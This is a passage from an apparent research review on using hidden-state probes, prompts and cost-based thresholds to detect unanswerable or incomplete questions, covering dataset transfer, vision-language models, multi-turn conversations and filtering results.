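Classifiers transfer well between datasets with the same kind of unanswerability, and wording can't easily explain this. Every question in this version of MuSiQue appears in both classes. The researchers made the unanswerable copy by replacing one necessary paragraph with the most similar paragraph that lacked the answer. A classifier using only the words had an AUROC of 0.48 on MuSiQue. Its AUROC on SUM was 0.24, which is below chance, probably because that dataset contains paired near-copies.

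Transfer between mathematics and passages depends heavily on the model and the layer. When Kamiński and colleagues first chose each model's layer using four of the datasets, transfer between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding the other two datasets changed the chosen layer in three models and widened the range to 0.38 to 0.94. At the low end, the probes rank most pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions in the wrong order, and a developer without labelled questions of the new kind could not detect this.

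Detectors of wrong answers also have trouble with new datasets. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Neither a linear probe nor a version with extra learned prompt vectors transferred reliably, perhaps because the datasets differed in answer format and type of error.

### Whether "nobody knows" is a separate signal

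Probes trained on SelfAware are nearly perfect on SelfAware but close to guessing on SUM. One explanation is that models represent questions nobody can answer differently from questions with missing information. Before the first transfer test, Kamiński and colleagues decided to call the signals separate if the average AUROC for probes tested on a new dataset was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the average for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them narrowly. All six met it when the researchers chose each layer using only the training dataset.

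Differences in wording could also explain these results. A classifier using only word counts, weighted to emphasize distinctive words, had an AUROC of 0.94 on both SelfAware and KUQ, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. Like SelfAware, KUQ takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so adding KUQ does not control for wording.

The researchers therefore removed from each hidden state the part that the words could predict. If $t$ is the list of weighted word counts for a question, they fitted a matrix $B$ and a constant $c$ on the training questions to predict the hidden state $h$, then kept only the remainder:

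$$h_{\text{rest}} = h - (Bt + c)$$

A probe on the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware, so the hidden states carry more than these word counts. But its transfer to SUM improved in every model, and in three of them it rose well above chance:

| Model | SelfAware to SUM | The same, with word content removed | KUQ to SUM, layer chosen on six datasets | KUQ to SUM, layer chosen on four |
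|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Part of the original failure therefore came from SelfAware's vocabulary. The last two columns show that the choice of layer can also change the conclusion.

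If "nobody knows" had its own representation, a SelfAware probe without the word content should work better on KUQ than on mathematics. It did in four models, clearly in Granite (0.78 compared with 0.53) but by only about 0.02 in the other three. In both Gemma models the probe worked better on mathematics.

The team also compared angles between difference-of-means directions. In all six models, the direction for unknowable questions was 5° to 16° farther from the plane of the mathematics and passage directions than those two were from each other. But angles depend on the scale of each number in the hidden state. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 37° apart, and dividing the first number in each by three puts them 90° apart. When they rescaled the hidden states so that all directions varied equally, as LEACE does, this difference disappeared in three models and reversed in the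 other three.

Kamiński and colleagues do not answer this question. Answering it would require answerable and unknowable questions written in the same style, which neither SelfAware nor KUQ provides.

### Questions about images

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) report broader transfer in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They trained probes to predict whether a model had misread text in an image, such as the number on a speed-limit sign. In their best design, they averaged the hidden states of the answer's tokens, trained a small neural network on each layer, and took a majority vote of the five best layers.

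Researchers trained the probes on HierText, a set of photographs and documents that contain text, and then tested them on four new sources of uncertainty. They covered the text with white boxes, added noise to the image, reworded questions to ask about text that wasn't there, or started the model's answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". On average, the probes correctly predicted whether the model should abstain 82.5% of the time. In seven of eight tests, the best design did better on the new cases than on HierText, where its accuracy was about 71%.

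A higher score on unfamiliar data suggests the new cases were easier. For example, covering the text makes most answers wrong, so a probe that almost always abstained would also score well.

The probes were much less accurate on datasets they had not been trained on. Yao and colleagues compared them with a method that measures agreement among five sampled answers. That method had the best average accuracy on new datasets in six of eight comparisons. In the other two, the probes had been trained on the broadest of the four datasets, which suggests that varied training data helps.

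On some image models, these methods barely beat chance. In *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, Kim, Song and Lim (2026) tested probes, output confidence and several other measures on InstructBLIP, an older model. Every AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54. A small neural network reached 0.77 on its training questions but only 0.51 on new ones.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A direction computed from its hidden states while it judged whether questions were answerable also separated answerable from unanswerable questions when it was simply answering, with an AUROC of 0.90. In a wider test, eight open models abstained on 11% of unanswerable questions when answering directly. When asked to judge answerability, they rejected 78% of the unanswerable questions but also 23% of the answerable ones.

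The datasets may explain part of the contrast. He and Chen trained a classifier to detect unanswerable questions from the question alone. It was right 90% of the time on MM-UPD, an earlier benchmark, but 54% of the time on UNK-VQA, which Kim, Song and Lim used, so the wording of UNK-VQA's questions gave probes fewer shortcuts to learn. But He and Chen filtered such shortcuts out of their own questions, so the difference between the models probably matters too.

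### Conversations that supply details one at a time

People often give an assistant the details of a problem over several messages. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of 666 tasks from conversations about document collections, found that models still struggle with unanswerable and incomplete questions in this setting. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that missing details are hard to notice because an incomplete request has no trace of them, whereas an ambiguous request contains its competing readings. A model can assume a value without saying so, and the assumption then affects every later reply.

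To test probes in conversations, Kamiński and colleagues followed a method from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which splits a complete instruction into pieces and reveals one per message. Their tasks are solving school mathematics problems, writing short Python functions and writing sentences based on a data record. A conversation counts as incomplete until the user has supplied every necessary piece. In about a fifth of conversations, the user has done so before the last message.

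Eight of the authors checked the generated conversations and found some optional details listed as necessary. After repairs, 423 conversations remained, with 1,661 labels, one after each user message.

Probes trained on single questions failed on these conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models in this test. AUROC was higher at the first one or two layers, at 0.77 to 0.85, but part of that signal came from surface wording. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe's score indicated that the user had given enough information when necessary details were still missing. On average, this happened 1.3 to 2.3 turns too early, so a system that used the probe as a filter would stop asking questions too soon.

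The direction that separates incomplete from complete conversations is 57 to 81 degrees away from the directions for single questions. The model's earlier replies contribute to this difference. Removing them raised Granite's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.829. The form of the messages may matter too, because an early message such as "I made 6 trays of them" is only a fragment, while an unanswerable problem in SUM reads like a finished question.

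A conversation can also reverse a probe's scores. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. After a user said it was "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as true.

They then trained a probe that could withstand this trick and replayed a conversation in which a model describes itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its scores reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. These conversations are extreme, and one about baking may change a model's hidden states much less.

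### Retraining on conversations

When Kamiński and colleagues trained new probes on the conversations themselves, AUROC rose to between 0.925 and 0.935. Much of this comes from timing, because conversations tend to become complete near the end. The fraction of messages that have arrived gives an AUROC of 0.934 by itself, although this fraction isn't available to a live assistant because it depends on how many messages are still to come.

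To reduce the influence of timing, the researchers compared only conversations that had reached the same turn. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81 over turns 2 to 4, and a classifier using the word counts of the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but these results give no evidence that they add anything to what the words provide. Word counts are also much easier to obtain.

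### Filtering single questions

Kamiński and colleagues also ran their probes as a live filter on four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They first converted each probe's raw score $s$ into a probability with *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to labelled validation questions:

$$p = \sigma(as + b)$$

When $p$ was at least 0.5, a fixed abstention replaced the model's answer. The probe used on each kind of question was trained only on the other kinds.

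The test used 2,368 questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. A reply succeeded if it abstained on an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. For comparison, the researchers tried a one-line prompt that told the model to abstain when it should. The table gives success rates.

| Model | No filter | Probe filter | One-line prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
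| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.636 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.427 | 0.609 | 0.663 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

The filter scores 0.15 to 0.21 higher than unfiltered answering but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the prompt. The gain over unfiltered answering is less impressive given that refusing every question would score 0.50 on this balanced test. For Granite and Ministral, the filter scores barely above 0.50.

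The filter's main fault is its threshold, which did not carry over to new datasets. For Qwen3.5 and Granite, the filter flagged 94% to 99% of the mathematics questions and none of those from SQuAD 2.0. Yet the probe ranked questions within a dataset better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of these two models with the four datasets. In Lavi and colleagues' experiment, too, the ranking partly carried over to new datasets but the threshold did not.

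A new threshold shared by all four datasets doesn't solve the problem. Raising it to 0.9 brought Qwen3.5's success rate to 0.603, and the best setting for Granite gave 0.549, but both rates are still below the prompt's. A higher threshold flags fewer answerable mathematics questions but can't catch any of the SQuAD questions that the filter already misses, so each dataset would need its own threshold.

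### Asking for a missing detail

In conversations, the filter can make the model ask for more information instead of abstaining. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on other conversations from the same benchmark. When a probe flagged a message, they prompted the model to ask one question about the most important missing detail. Another language model then chose the unrevealed piece of information that answered the question, and a program sent it word for word. A human judge approved 56 of 60 sampled exchanges.

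In one task, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. After the user's message about the six trays, the probe's probability that information was missing was 0.995, and the model asked how many muffins each tray held. After the user answered, the probability was 0.793, and the model asked for the price. Once the user gave the price, the probability fell to 0.345 and the model answered $144, although the user hadn't yet mentioned the donation. The user mentioned it in the next message, and the model corrected its answer to $108.

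The table gives the share of conversations that ended with a correct result. The restating prompt repeats all the user's messages before the final answer. "Perfect detector" uses the true labels to decide when to ask, and "random timing" asks about as often as the probe filter but at random moments.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
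| Restating prompt | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe filter | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Perfect detector | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random timing | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |

The probe filter helped Granite and Gemma, hurt Qwen3.5 and made no clear difference to Ministral. It did not beat the restating prompt on any model, and was 0.144 behind it on Qwen3.5 and Granite.

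Between 74% and 88% of the probe's questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random times. But perfect detection would raise the success rate by at most 0.08, and on Qwen3.5 even the perfect detector did worse than no filter. Failing to detect missing information did little harm because, as in Maria's case, the models usually revised a premature answer once the remaining details arrived.

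Most of the remaining loss therefore comes from how the models ask and what they do with the replies. In 62% to 77% of the filtered conversations, the model asked at least one question that none of the unrevealed pieces could answer. Making the models keep asking might help, since a filter that did so until the user had revealed every piece, including the optional ones, beat the perfect detector on all four models. A real assistant couldn't use this filter because it requires the total number of pieces.

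### How rare unanswerable questions are

Flags also become less precise when unanswerable questions are rarer than in these balanced tests. If a detector has recall $r$ and flags a share $f$ of answerable questions, and a share $\pi$ of all questions is unanswerable, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $r = 0.85$ and $f = 0.10$, precision depends on $\pi$ as follows:

| Unanswerable share | Correct flags per 1,000 questions | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
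|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425 | 50 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 170 | 80 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 42.5 | 95 | 0.31 |

The share of questions that are unanswerable depends on the product. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that fills in forms from a student's documents. In automated tests, the assistant flagged about 15% to 20% of form questions as unanswerable. That figure includes false alarms, so it isn't the same as $\pi$. If a detector with the rates above flagged 17.5% of questions, the true share would be $(0.175 - 0.10)/(0.85 - 0.10)$, or 10%, and about half of its flags would be wrong.

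*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured a drop of this kind. Its probe flags answers containing claims that the supplied documents don't support. On a test set where 35% of answers contained such claims, the probe's F1 was 0.763. On the answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, where about 10% did, F1 was about 0.40 at the same threshold. The lower base rate doesn't explain the whole drop, because AUROC was also lower on those answers (0.81 and 0.82, compared with 0.89 overall).

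### Setting a threshold from costs

The best threshold also depends on how harmful each error is. Let $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ be the cost of withholding a good answer and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of answering an unanswerable question. If $p$ is the probability that a question is unanswerable, flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and answering it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p$ is above

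$$p^* = \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

This rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. Developers who can't judge how bad each error is can limit the error rate instead, as Wagner's certified rules do.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from a widely used software library, states that it works if the classifier is calibrated and the data are representative. A probe calibrated on a balanced dataset fails the second condition when only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable. If each class otherwise looks the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

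$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Going from 50% to 5% divides the odds by 19, so an old probability of 0.90 becomes 0.32. A threshold of 0.1 on the corrected scale corresponds to 0.68 on the old one. The correction can't fix a probe like the filter above, whose scores shifted in different directions on mathematics and passages.

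Kamiński and colleagues also tried a cost-based threshold in conversations. They set the cost of an extra exchange at 0.1, with another 0.7 if the user had already said enough. For a model that answers complete questions with accuracy $A$, their threshold is

$$\tau^* = \frac{0.1 + 0.7 - 1 + A}{A + 0.7}$$

With $A = 0.8$, the model should ask when the probability of missing information is above 0.4. This threshold hardly changed the success rate on three models but cut Gemma's from 0.584 to 0.407. One possible reason is that the formula is correct only if asking always leads to a right answer, and the perfect detector's results show that it often doesn't.

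### Access and computing

The detectors also differ in what a developer needs in order to run them.

| Detector | Access | Labelled examples | Extra computing per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint or restating prompt | Text only | None | A slightly longer prompt |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | A few, for the threshold | One full answer per sample |
| Answer margin | Output scores | A few, for the threshold | One pass over a second prompt |
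| Probe on the answering model | Hidden states | Hundreds or thousands | Almost none |
| Probe on a separate model | Text of the reply, plus any open model | About 15,000 in Rathmayr and colleagues' study | One pass through the second model |

A probe on the answering model adds little computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed to have another language model check each request, and had similar error rates. But probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combined scores from different tokens.

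Training the probes also takes little compute. Kamiński and colleagues fitted all of theirs on CPUs. Their whole project took about 200 hours on GPUs, about half of it for the conversations with the simulated user.

Rathmayr and colleagues' method also works for closed commercial models. They give the documents, the question and the finished answer to a separate open model, then train a probe on that model's hidden states. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, checking an answer took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center graphics processor. The probe's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.42 to 0.73 for asking the same models whether the answer was supported. However, the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled answers, and the researchers tried only one wording of the prompt. Because the method needs a finished answer, it can't prevent an answer from being written, but it can be used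 to withhold one.

A developer with access to hidden states can combine the two approaches. In Kramár and colleagues' system, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a prompted model. The system made fewer errors than the prompted model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. For unanswerable questions, the gain would depend on whether probes and prompts fail on different questions. Zhang and colleagues found that combining the two scores beat using either one alone on SQuAD 2.0, which suggests that the failures differ to some extent.
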